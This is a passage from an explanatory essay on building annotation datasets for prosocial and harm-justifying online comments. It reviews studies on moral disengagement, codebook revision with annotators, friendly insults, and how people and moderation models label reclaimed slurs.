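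Friedman and colleagues list eight mechanisms, but not the same eight as Bandura. They make victimisation a separate mechanism, while Bandura treats seeing oneself as a faultless victim as part of attributing blame. They also leave out diffusion of responsibility. Bandura quotes a guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions and said, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner." No mechanism on the 2021 list quite describes how the guard divides up the responsibility until none is left for himself.

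The six attributes cover parts of five mechanisms on the researchers' own list. They left out the other three for practical reasons:

- To recognise a euphemism, a reader has to know that the writer could have chosen a harsher word.
- To notice that a writer has disregarded the harm, a reader has to think about what is missing from the text.
- Advantageous comparison seemed the easiest of the three to label, but the researchers found too few examples in their first search.

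These are reasonable grounds for leaving three mechanisms out of a small first dataset. But courteous writers can use those three most easily, since none requires a hostile word. Friedman and colleagues warn that moral disengagement can be subtle, so a detector of open hatred would miss some of it. A classifier trained on their examples, which come largely from extremists, would learn mainly from the less subtle kind.

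They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and tested it on parts of the dataset it had not trained on. Its performance varied across the six attributes.

| Attribute | Applies to | Times used | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent | Physical or sexual violence, literal or metaphorical | 191 | 0.64 |
| Condemned | Anyone or anything the writer presents as morally bad | 1,141 | 0.61 |
| Harmed | Anyone the writer presents as a victim | 462 | 0.57 |
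| Responsible | Anyone the writer holds responsible for an action | 347 | 0.56 |
| Dehumanised | Anyone the writer describes as an animal, disease, demon, disaster or machine | 295 | 0.50 |
| Justified | Anyone or anything the writer presents as morally good or necessary | 253 | 0.29 |

The classifier missed 73% of the spans that people had labelled "justified", and was wrong about 63% of the spans it gave that label. Friedman and colleagues expect more examples to improve all the scores, but a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because "violent" had the fewest examples and the best score. Writers usually describe violence with distinctive words ("raid", "kill", "destroyed"), but they can justify it with almost any word of approval.

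The attribute's definition may also be too broad. People can present someone as morally good without justifying any harm, so annotators could have applied the label to ordinary praise as well as to excuses. The researchers had not yet collected enough ratings to measure agreement, so it is unclear whether people would have done much better than the classifier.

### Three scales and no "justified" label

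In *Directed Social Regard*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and several colleagues from the 2021 study replaced the attributes with three scales, each from −1 to 1. They based the scales on Bandura's theory and on Brown and Levinson's account of face. Their new dataset has 1,838 texts, including posts from the 2021 dataset, Reddit posts, *New York Times* articles and comments, and tweets about a French election.

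Three NLP experts marked 13,893 spans in these texts, with help from a model that suggested some of them. About two-thirds were characters, and the rest were "topics", which include events and abstract ideas. Four temporary workers, whom the researchers trained through group discussions, then spent eight weeks scoring the spans with sliders. They placed every span on the scale from opposed to advocated, but used the other two scales only for characters.

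| Scale | What the annotator judges | Alpha after filtering | Best model's R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed–advocated | Does the writer want to hinder the target or defend it? | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Harmful–helpful | Does the writer see the target as a source of harm or of help? | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Victimised–aided | Does the writer think that others have harmed or helped the target? | 0.73 | 0.67 |

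The researchers filtered the scores before calculating alpha. They removed scores that did not follow the instructions and reviewed those that differed most from other annotators' scores, for example when one person had marked a target as opposed and another as advocated. Some of these differences were surely mistakes in using the slider, but others may have been real disagreements about what a writer meant, and removing those raises alpha. The figures therefore describe the cleaned dataset and probably overstate how well four new annotators would agree.

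The best model, a version of DeBERTa, predicted opposition and advocacy well but harm much less well. Part of its success came from extra training examples in which the researchers had swapped the names of countries, organisations and causes but kept the scores the same. Training on the same sentences with the same scores for "Russia" and "Nigeria" makes a model less likely to rate a sentence badly just because it contains either name. On the harmful–helpful scale, the extra examples raised R², the share of the variation in the annotators' scores that the model's predictions account for, from 0.45 to 0.57.

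The researchers interpret combinations of scores, since none of the three scales measures justification. In their example "How can they do this to the children??", "they" are scored as harmful and opposed and "children" as victimised and advocated, so the writer is condemning a harm and siding with its victims. The writer may be blaming the victim if a character is victimised but opposed, or justifying the harm if a character is harmful but advocated.

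The researchers searched five existing collections of posts for spans that were both harmful and advocated. They counted a score as harmful or advocated if it was at least 0.15 from zero. Such spans appeared significantly more often in tweets gathered for hate speech research and in posts from the "manosphere", a network of anti-feminist forums, than in tweets about the #MeToo movement, the Baltimore protests or the slogan "All Lives Matter". According to the researchers, the spans were often threats in the hate speech collection and calls for retaliation against feminism in the manosphere posts.

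This is encouraging evidence for comparing communities, where many errors can cancel out, but much weaker evidence about any single comment. On the harmful–helpful scale, the model's typical error was 0.12, so a neutral span needs only a slightly larger error than usual to count as harmful. The researchers also tested each scale separately and did not ask people whether the spans that scored as both harmful and advocated justified a harm. Others will find this hard to check because restrictions attached to US defence funding prevent the team from sharing its annotations.

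### What the scores add to older labels

To see how the scales relate to existing labels, the researchers ran their model on the Bridging Benchmark and compared comments on which at least four in five annotators agreed. Comments with moral outrage averaged −0.25 on the scale from opposed to advocated, significantly lower than comments without it, while comments with respect averaged 0.23, significantly higher than those without. Individual scores varied widely around these averages, so a span's score would poorly predict the label of the whole comment.

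The scores do show whom the feeling is directed at. Outraged writers were more opposed to the people they called "you" or "they" but slightly more supportive of "I" and "we", whereas respect made no difference to how writers referred to themselves. The researchers conclude that the scales complement the older labels but can't replace them. They didn't report how either label relates to harm, so we can't tell from the comparison whether respectful comments justify harm less often than others. Paul's comment, for example, might be respectful and still justify harm.

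The scales can also show two communities judging the same people differently, as Bandura would expect. He writes that "the same violent acts are different things to different people", depending on which side they support. Compared with writers in the other collections, those in the "All Lives Matter" tweets supported "cop" and "officer" more, and those in the tweets about the Baltimore protests opposed them more. One score per tweet would not show this, since people can be angry on behalf of the police or at them.

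### Supporting a person and justifying an act

These four comments about the park, Paul's and three invented for comparison, suggest that people can support someone who did harm without approving of the harm. If so, the combination of "harmful" and "advocated" doesn't work as a label for justified harm. The scores are what an annotator would probably give.

| Comment | Person responsible for the harm | Does it justify the harm? |
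| --- | --- | --- |
| "The police smashed up those tents, and good for them." | Harmful, advocated | Yes |
| "The police were wrong to smash up those tents, but they need better training, not death threats." | Harmful, advocated | No |
| "I can't stand the mayor, but she was right to have those tents smashed up." | Harmful, opposed | Yes |
| "Clearing the camp was the best thing anyone could have done for those people." | Nobody harmful | Yes |

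The combination gives the right answer only for the first comment. In the second, the writer defends people but condemns what they did. In the third, the writer approves of the act but dislikes the person who did it. Four comments can't show how often such mismatches occur in real data. In hate speech, support for a violent group probably does tend to mean support for its violence, but a news site's readers often criticise people they support and agree with politicians they dislike.

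The annotators score harm from the writer's point of view, and Paul does not think that anyone did harm. His comment presents the people from the camp as having received help, so an annotator who follows the instructions would score them as aided. The harmful–helpful scale will therefore miss the justification of a writer who has fully convinced himself that a harmful act was kind, although Bandura considers this kind of justification the most powerful.

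The 2021 scheme would work better for the mayor and Paul, because its annotators can label the act itself as justified. But to mark "clearing the camp" as an event, they first have to decide that it was harmful, which contradicts Paul's own account. One annotator might think of people sleeping in the cold and another of a park that children can use again. Dataset builders can avoid this disagreement by following the writer's view, but then they will miss the most successful justifications. If they let annotators judge the harm for themselves, the labels will partly reflect the annotators' politics. A codebook could at least separate the two judgements by having annotators decide first whether the act harmed anyone and then whether the writer presents it as right, deserved or necessary.

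### Which values does the writer appeal to?

Another approach is to label the moral values in a text. Most datasets that do this use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement starts from gut feelings and reasoning comes afterwards. The theory groups these feelings into pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Later versions add liberty and oppression. According to *MFTCXplain* (2025), the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains more than 35,000 tweets labelled with the original pairs, and a Reddit version covers about 16,000 comments.

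These labels identify the value a writer appeals to but not what the writer uses it for. Someone who condemns an attack and someone who defends it as protecting children may both get "care" or "harm". Dana, who objects that the tents were people's homes, and Paul, who says that destroying them was good for the people inside, may both get these labels too. *MFTCXplain* also points out that the existing datasets don't record why annotators chose a label, so users can't tell the two uses apart afterwards. Even the values can be hard to identify. *MoralBERT* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.32 for Facebook posts about vaccination, although the annotators were researchers who knew the theory.

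Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied the use of values in argument more directly in *The Moralization Corpus*. They define a moralization as a passage in which someone invokes a moral value to support a demand. One example is a call to limit the number of refugees for the sake of Germans' safety. Annotators marked the demand and labelled the values using six moral foundations. If the demand was only implied, they wrote it out, restating a complaint that women earn less than men as "Women should be paid equally". They also marked who makes the demand, who should act on it, who would benefit and who would lose.

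The researchers collected 11,503 passages by searching German newspapers, parliamentary debates, books and Wikipedia discussions for about 3,000 words that often signal morality. Most of the passages were not moralizations, because people also use words such as "poverty" or "justice" to report facts. Two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed on which passages were moralizations with a kappa of 0.71. Three experts later reread the test set passages first labeled neutral and reclassified 278 of them. The researchers did not recheck the rest of the corpus, where 18% of passages are moralizations, compared with 45% in the test set. Much of that difference probably comes from implicit demands that both original annotators missed.

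Familiarity with the definition also made a clear difference. In a separate trial with 150 passages, student assistants labeled 23–24% as moralizations and experts labeled 38% on average, compared with 49% in the corpus itself. Five language models, including GPT-5 mini, averaged 59%. The models often mislabeled neutral passages or quotations that contained words such as "duty" and "right". When they missed a moralization, it was usually because the demand was implicit.

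Becker and colleagues stress that a moralization can be good or bad, and they did not set out to find justifications of harm. The call for equal pay and the call to limit refugees have the same structure. To use the corpus to study justifications of harm, someone would have to annotate whether meeting each demand would harm anyone. The annotators' fourth role, the person who would lose, seems suited to this, but it occurred only 0.10 times per moralization, compared with 0.65 for people who would benefit. The researchers take this as a sign that moralizations emphasise good outcomes over blame. Another likely reason is that people who argue for a policy prefer not to mention who would lose from it.

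### Datasets that label violence

Dataset builders can also ask whether a text justifies violence, a narrower question than whether it justifies harm. HatEval asks this only about violence against women. Vio-Lens, a dataset of Bengali comments from a 2023 competition on detecting incitement, covers any justification of violence but doesn't give it a separate label. *BanglaNLP at BLP-2023 Task 1* (2023) describes the dataset's "passive violence" category as containing both justifications and abusive or derogatory language.

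Two of its examples show that this merger puts justifications of violence and ordinary abuse under one label. One commenter writes that anyone who steals votes is bound to end up murdered, which blames the victims in advance. Another insults a group of students and says that innocent people are dying because of them. Both comments count as passive violence, although the second writer is angry about the deaths. Of the 4,030 comments in the training and development sets, 1,339 (about a third) have this label, compared with 15% for direct violence. A moderator who used a classifier trained on these comments to find justifications would also get a large amount of ordinary abuse, and a researcher who wanted only the justifications would have to relabel all 1,339.

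Other definitions of violence leave justification out. The 30,000 posts in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) come from an incel forum, the social network Parler and political forums on Reddit. Annotators labelled a post violent only if it contained a threat or actual use of force that was likely to cause harm. That definition suits finding people who are about to attack. It would probably exclude "They had it coming", written the day after an attack, because the post contains no threat.

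Paul's comment would not count in any of these datasets, because he doesn't threaten anyone or mention violence. Dataset builders who want to cover comments like his need a label for justifications of harm in general, and many examples from people who are neither extremists nor angry.

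## Writing and revising the definitions with annotators

A theory gives dataset builders only the first draft of a definition. They find its flaws when people apply it to real comments, but researchers often leave this stage out of their papers. Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues described it in unusual detail for the Bridging Benchmark. They write in the dataset's online repository, *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, that theory-driven definitions "often clash with the intuitive understanding an annotator may have".

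### From more than 20 concepts to six

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues started with more than 20 concepts that might help describe prosocial conversation. To choose among them, they ran two pilot studies on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In each pilot, 40 crowd workers judged whether each concept was present in a post and how strongly. There were just over 200 posts per pilot, and about five people judged each one.

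In the first pilot, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, so on some concepts the workers agreed barely more than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the definitions, alpha rose for almost every concept in the second pilot, ranging from 0.12 to 0.43. These workers did not discuss the posts with each other, so better wording is a likely reason for the improvement.

The researchers kept the six concepts that seemed most useful for describing prosocial comments. They published only the ranges, so readers can't tell whether the researchers dropped an important concept because people disagreed about it.

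| Label | What the comment's author does | Research behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-argued points without disrespect or provocation | Work on evidence in constructive comments, and on "integrative complexity", which means combining several perspectives |
| Curiosity | Tries to clarify something or asks follow-up questions | Work on "behavioural complexity", which includes asking questions to understand another point of view |
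| Respect | Shows regard, deference or courtesy towards views other than their own | Politeness research, including the Stanford corpus, and proposals for ranking systems that bridge divides |
| Compassion | Identifies with other people's feelings, or shows concern or support | Studies of supportive language, and Bao and colleagues' work on prosocial outcomes |
| Alienation | Describes an opponent as less human, inferior or outside a group's norms | The idea that people give less moral consideration to those they see as less than human |
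| Moral outrage | Directs anger, disgust or frustration at people who violate ethical standards | Research showing that approval from other users encourages people to express more outrage |

Politeness research directly supports the respect label. The team also read Papacharissi on civility and the 2021 study of moral disengagement, but cited them only in a general list of literature. The alienation label covers some of what Rossini calls intolerance, as well as dehumanisation, which is one of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. None of the six labels marks the moral justification of harm, so annotators would have no label for it in Paul's comment about the camp.

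### What the annotators made of the definitions

For the full dataset, the researchers replaced crowd workers with people they hired through a staffing agency. They interviewed each candidate for half an hour and asked them to explain their reasoning aloud as they labelled examples. The paper describes two groups of four annotators, but both the paper and the repository give the total as seven.

Each group had three 90-minute training sessions. Annotators labelled examples on their own and then compared answers, and the researchers rewrote the definitions that annotators found confusing. The annotators then practised alone for two and a half hours. The researchers did not change the definitions after training.

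Compassion was a difficult label because it combines several qualities. Some people take it to mean seeing another person's perspective, as in "I can see why parents want the park back," which doesn't express much warmth. Others take it to mean sharing that person's feelings, as in "My heart breaks for those families." Annotators who count only one of these qualities as compassion will apply the label too rarely, and those who accept anything related to it will apply it too often.

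One annotator complained that many of the definitions "were either very limiting, or too broadly open to interpretation". Another advised the researchers not to settle the definitions until after the training week. But new difficulties kept appearing for weeks, especially when a new batch of comments involved unfamiliar politics or slang. One annotator said the annotators had to devise more specific definitions themselves as the project went on. The official wording had stopped changing by then, so the dataset doesn't include the rules they worked out later.

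The annotators worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks. A researcher met each group online every week to go over its agreement scores and discuss difficult comments. Many annotators found it useful to hear how their colleagues had read a comment. The later meetings were mainly about motivation and mental health, because so much of the material was hostile. One annotator found the work at times "disillusioning and demoralizing". Most of these remarks come from a survey and individual interviews at the end of the project.

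### Two versions of "respect" and "alienation"

The paper and the repository define curiosity the same way but word the other five definitions differently. The researchers don't explain the differences or state which version the annotators used. Some comments would get different labels under the two versions, including these about the park, which are all newly made up except Ruth's.

| Comment | Label in question | By the paper's wording | By the repository's wording |
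| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Thanks for the shelter's list. I had no idea." | Respect | No | Yes |
| "There's a serious case for clearing the park, but I come down against it." | Respect | Yes | Doubtful |
| "You rich people don't care if we freeze." | Alienation | Probably not | Yes |
| "Poor souls, they can't look after themselves like we can." | Alienation | Probably not | Yes |

The paper's definition of respect requires some difference of opinion. The repository's definition requires "deference or appreciation to others", or a comment that "acknowledges the validity of another person". Thanking someone meets the repository's definition, but it is less clear whether taking an argument seriously does if the comment mentions no person. One of the paper's own examples of respect, a comment thanking someone for a term the commenter didn't know, fits the repository's definition better than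 the paper's.

The paper's version suits a dataset about bridging divides. If a site ranked comments by the repository's version, the top comments might mostly be from people thanking their own side.

The paper's definition of alienation requires the target to be an "opposing individual or group". The repository's definition drops this condition and adds any statement that sets "us" against "them". It therefore covers condescension that the paper's definition would probably miss, such as that of the writer who pities the "poor souls" and portrays them as inferior without opposing them. But it also covers Ruth's angry complaint, which contrasts "you rich people" with "we", though she has good reason to complain after losing her tent.

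The paper's definition of compassion mentions only feelings, while the repository's also includes "viewpoint". "I can see why parents want the park back" would therefore count as compassionate only under the repository's definition. The annotators were divided on this same point.

### How much did agreement improve?

The team compared its alpha scores with those of an earlier dataset of similar size. The crowd workers who labelled that dataset followed a template and could not give feedback to its writers.

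| Label | Earlier crowd workers | Bridging Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |
| Respect | No data | 0.489 |
| Compassion | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Reasoning | 0.314 | 0.435 |

The average gain was 0.248 for the five labels with data from both groups, or 0.20 without curiosity. Annotators can recognise curiosity partly by looking for a question, but they have to judge whether a point is well reasoned.

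Schmer-Galunder and colleagues credit their method for the improvement. They may be right, but the new annotators differed from the crowd workers in selection, training and working conditions, as well as in holding meetings. The definitions may have differed too, because the paper's table lists reasoning as "constructive" and compassion as "empathy". To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers would have needed two similar groups to label the same comments using the same definitions, with only one group holding meetings.

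The choice of comments could also have raised alpha. The researchers preselected comments with a model, and later limited their length and dropped those that mentioned "Trudeau" or "Canada". They noticed that in weeks when most of the comments were toxic, agreement on reasoning and compassion fell as annotators searched for any example. Crowd workers given a less favourable mix would have had a lower alpha even if they were just as careful.

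The pay scheme rewarded speed, although the researchers compare their approach to "deep reading". Annotators had to label at least 30 comments an hour, which leaves two minutes for each comment and 20 seconds for each of the six labels. One group worked faster than this with good agreement, so the researchers raised its pay from $15 to $18 an hour and its minimum to 40 comments an hour. Some annotators reached 60, or ten seconds per label. Bonuses at the end also depended on how much each person had contributed. Annotators saw their agreement scores every week, which may have given them a reason to answer as their colleagues would.

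The annotators also had similar backgrounds and politics. All seven who answered the survey lived in or around Minneapolis and Saint Paul and had a university degree. Three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to answer. (The paper's text mentions only one left-of-centre annotator, which contradicts its survey.) One annotator wrote that it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. Labels such as alienation and moral outrage depend on what annotators consider normal or unethical, so people with similar politics could agree with each other more than the wider public would.

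The researchers acknowledge that they need annotators from other cultures and with other political views, and that annotators should see the comments before and after the one they are judging. They admit that the method is slow and expensive, but think it may be worthwhile if it produces better data. The published evidence shows that the annotators agreed more, but it does not show that a classifier trained on their labels would serve readers better.

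### Agreement and accuracy

Discussing a comment can raise agreement because people notice something they had missed, or because they give in to whoever sounds most certain. When a question has a known answer, researchers can check which happened. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied deliberation among crowd workers on one objective and one subjective task. They found that deliberation can make answers more accurate, but whether a group could settle a disagreement depended partly on why its members had disagreed. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found a similar benefit among language models. The models' private ratings of research papers were closer to expert verdicts after a discussion than before it, so they had not merely conformed in public.

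Schmer-Galunder and colleagues accept that alpha measures how closely annotators agree, not how good their labels are. They also reject the idea that each text has a single correct label. In their view, a correct label may be one that a group reaches by interpreting the text together. This is a reasonable position on a quality like respect, but it makes their agreement scores weaker evidence, because if the group's discussion decides what is correct, its agreement afterwards can't also show that it decided well.

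Researchers can check whether agreement improves because of the codebook or because of the people who discussed it. Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, did this with labels for the shortcuts reviewers use to dismiss papers, such as calling a result unoriginal without evidence. Two annotators started with existing guidelines. The team then added missing categories and fuller descriptions, and later an example for each category. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and then to 0.52. Annotators who had not helped write the guidelines then repeated all three rounds and reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. Reading the guidelines was therefore enough to get most of the improvement, although the last round used new excerpts, which may have been easier.

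Some codebooks fail this test. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78, while outsiders using only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled some difficult cases in conversation without writing the rules down. The Bridging Benchmark's annotators made their own rules after training, so outsiders using its published definitions could well see a similar drop in agreement.

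Better wording in a codebook can also raise agreement without any discussion between annotators. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, kept their three coders from talking about difficult texts because discussion could create shared rules that the codebook didn't contain. They added clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and advice on mixed cases to their codebook for finding references to an adversary's domestic politics, and alpha on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Other annotators would probably gain less, since the three coders were the researchers themselves and had seen the texts before.

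### Revising "prosocial" for a shooting game

Kocielnik, Kim and colleagues (2025) published every version of their definition in *Prosocial Behavior Detection in Player Game Chat*. Their data were 960 samples of *Call of Duty* chat, each containing one player's messages from a match. GPT-4o labelled the samples, and experts from the game's publisher reviewed the cases where its labels differed from the human labels. The experts then either corrected the label or approved GPT-4o's drafted change to the definition.

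| Version | Main change | Disagreement between model and human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Behaviour "intended" to benefit another player | 25.4% |
| 2 | Behaviour that benefits players or the community, with examples | 22.4% |
| 3 | Excludes asking for help without offering any, and merely pointing out harm to the team | 19.3% |
| 4 | Excludes accusations, threats to abandon the team and toxicity towards it, and includes help with equipment | 14.7% |
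| 5 | Tidies the wording and mentions repeated nagging | 12.8% |
| 6 | Excludes excessive complaints and pleading that floods the chat | 9.7% |

Version 2 removed the writer's intention from the definition and changed about 91% of it, but reduced disagreement by only three points. Later edits were much smaller but together reduced disagreement by almost 13 points, mostly by stating what does not count. Theories usually describe the clearest cases of a quality, so dataset builders may have to find these exclusions in their own data.

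Some of the fall in disagreement has other causes. The experts also changed 1–2% of the labels in each of the last four rounds, and they measured disagreement on the same samples they had used to revise the definition. They stopped once disagreement was below 10% and precision, the share of samples labelled prosocial that really are prosocial, was above 0.95. On new chat from another *Call of Duty* game, precision was only 0.87.

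The exclusions also changed what "prosocial" means. Kocielnik and colleagues call this "definition drift" and recommend keeping every version of the definition. The final one excludes anyone who questions other people's motives, which may suit a game where players blame their team after every defeat. On a news site, it would exclude Ruth's complaint that rich people don't care whether she freezes. Another team could copy the definition and get high annotator agreement without noticing that it had made this choice.

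### Where should experts spend their time?

Dataset builders rarely have enough time to discuss every disputed comment. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using a few hours of expert help to improve a codebook for labelling what tutors do in lessons. The researchers had six language models label statements using an early draft, then picked out cases on which the models disagreed. Two experts helped revise the draft in three different ways. To test each revision, the researchers had the models label 4,032 other statements and compared their answers with labels the experts had already agreed on.

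| Codebook | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Early draft | 53.4% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed revisions | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave their reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts revised the draft themselves over six months | 57.8% |

Editing a model's suggestions took each expert nearly an hour and achieved almost nothing. Labelling 60 disputed cases and giving reasons took each expert just under three hours, and a model used their answers to write the best codebook. However, the two experts had already spent six months on the project and knew the material very well. He et al. acknowledge that a faster method may give people less chance to learn from the data. The test also used only language models as annotators, so people might still find the experts' own codebook easier to follow.

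*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, compared rules that its author had written in advance with a codebook developed later. Six language models used each to label 198 conversations, none of which had supplied examples for the codebook. Their agreement with the author's labels (kappa) was 0.68–0.81 with the early rules and 0.84–0.91 with the codebook. The author wrote both sets of instructions and the labels, so the higher agreement shows that the codebook conveyed the author's judgement better, but not whether that judgement was sound.

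As a precaution, Tai and Li find the cause of an error before changing the codebook. They look for labels that annotators often confuse and read five to ten of the affected texts. They leave a rule alone if it is clear and the annotator ignored it, if the supposedly correct labels are inconsistent, or if a solution would require a new decision about what the concept means. They rewrite only wording that is incomplete or contradictory, then test the new wording on texts they have not used before.

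Two rules in the codebook about credit for European summits conflicted: one treated statements about what Europe "must" do as neutral description, while another allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. After the conflict was resolved, a language model's F1 for statements that shared credit with others rose from 0.589 to 0.653 on new texts.

### An order of steps

These studies suggest the following order for a new set of prosocial labels:

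1. Draft each definition from theory, with at least one real example and a note of what it excludes. Pilot it with people who had no part in writing it, and publish the results for any concept that you drop.

2. Have two or more annotators label a small batch separately and then discuss it. For *SWE-chat* (2026), two annotators revised their codebook until they agreed on ten items, and only then labelled 90 new ones. Don't give up after one bad round. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), which labels psychological defences, kappa fell from 0.496 to 0.426 after a change to the procedure, but reached 0.667 two rounds later.

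3. Sort the disagreements by cause. A careless reading needs a corrected label, and an unclear rule needs new wording. If annotators understand the rule but still read the comment differently, don't force a decision. Nakamura and colleagues warn that putting every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators could record "No consensus" after a group discussion.

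4. Write every decision from the meetings into the codebook, including the small ones. Save the old wording and recheck any earlier labels that the change affects.

5. Give the codebook to new annotators and have them label new comments without talking to anyone. If they agree much less than the original group did, go back to step 3. It is usually better to repair the codebook than to keep retraining people, as *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) also advises.

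6. Fix the wording and start the main annotation. Have annotators label each comment alone before they discuss any of them, and keep those first answers. After a discussion, measure agreement on comments that nobody has discussed, as the researchers did for *FactPICO* (2024), a dataset of medical summaries.

7. Publish the exact wording that the annotators used, together with any rules they agreed on along the way.

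## Recognising comments that the definitions misread

Discussing disagreements helps annotators find unclear rules, but it can't reveal a comment that they all misread in the same way. Such a comment gets the wrong label and raises the agreement score. Dataset builders can still look for these comments, because the same few kinds are misread in one dataset after another. In most of these kinds, the wording suggests an attitude that the writer doesn't have.

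### Insults between friends

Suppose Dana mentions that she spent the night handing out blankets, and an old friend replies, "You absolute idiot, you'll catch your death. Save me a place tomorrow." A codebook with a list of insults would label the reply impolite because it contains "idiot". Dana would probably read it as affection and an offer of help.

*Towards an anatomy of impoliteness* (Culpeper, 1996) discusses "mock impoliteness", rudeness that nobody is supposed to take seriously. Friends show how close they are by saying something obviously rude and obviously untrue. The joke works only if the words really are rude, so a better list of insults won't distinguish it from real impoliteness. *Strategies*, a Lancaster University web page about Culpeper's research, warns against counting rude phrases and assuming that each one is impolite.

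In *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025) measured how often that assumption fails. They searched 11.5 million words of recorded British conversation for stock phrases such as "shut up" and "you" followed by an insult. Each of them then judged the same 231 examples in context. On average, they judged 63% impolite, even though they counted friendly insults as impolite. The rate was 91% for "shut up" but only 45% for "damn you" and its stronger version.

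Friendly insults were also hard to identify. All three researchers agreed on only six of the 38 examples that at least one of them had marked as banter. They are specialists and could read the surrounding conversation, although they couldn't hear the speakers' tone or see their gestures. Annotators who see a single comment from a stranger have much less information.

Comments that repeated someone else's rudeness caused more false matches than banter did, and were easier to spot. At least one of the three researchers marked 63 examples as reports or discussions of rude language, and all three agreed on 35. A codebook can handle many of these cases by giving quoted abuse its own label.

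Misreading banter most harms the people who use it often. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) drew on research showing that LGBTQ people use mock impoliteness to cope with hostility. They ran the tweets of well-known American drag queens through Perspective, which rated many of the accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Perspective has changed since then, but any classifier that learns mainly from rude words can make the same error.

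One possible fix is to show annotators what happened next. Culpeper and colleagues treat a challenge from the other person as evidence that a remark was impolite, so the label "impolite" would be easier to defend if Dana had replied "That was uncalled for". Her silence would be less informative, because people sometimes laugh off or ignore insults that hurt. Annotators therefore also need the options "friendly" and "can't tell".

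### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

People sometimes use slurs for their own group to show pride or closeness. A codebook will mislabel these posts if it treats every slur as hateful, but it will miss real attacks if it excuses slurs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the anti-gay f-word. They asked members of the targeted groups whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not.

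For each post, the researchers compared the share of annotators who would report it with Perspective's "identity attack" score. The table gives the average gap between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Slur | Gap if the author is in the group | Gap if the author is outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores were close to the ones Black annotators wanted for posts by outsiders, but far from the ones they wanted for posts by other Black people. The samples were small, with six to nine annotators for each slur, and annotators from the same group often disagreed.

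Platforms are now replacing Perspective with language models that are given a written policy, and that policy could in theory allow reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems, four general-purpose and four built for moderation, on the same 300 posts. They compared each system's label, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the annotators' majority label. If a system could report only that a post was harmful, they counted that as "derogatory".

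None of the systems did well, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, which is worse than guessing. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers built it mainly to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

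A well-written policy did not prevent misreadings either. LlamaGuard 3's policy prohibits speech that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, and a reclaimed slur normally does neither. The system still flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to greater leniency towards both. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the model may also have got slightly better at telling them apart,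 but the lower estimates for derogatory posts would let more real abuse through.

The models' explanations did not show whether they had understood the definitions. When given the definitions, models used their wording to justify both answers. For posts with the n-word, "reclamatory" became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. Dataset builders who check a model's reasoning by reading its explanations could easily mistake use of the definitions' vocabulary for understanding.

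The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and several are small, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. But a stronger model would still lack any information that the post doesn't contain. The human annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while a system such as LlamaGuard 3 received only the post. That difference probably explains some of the disagreement.

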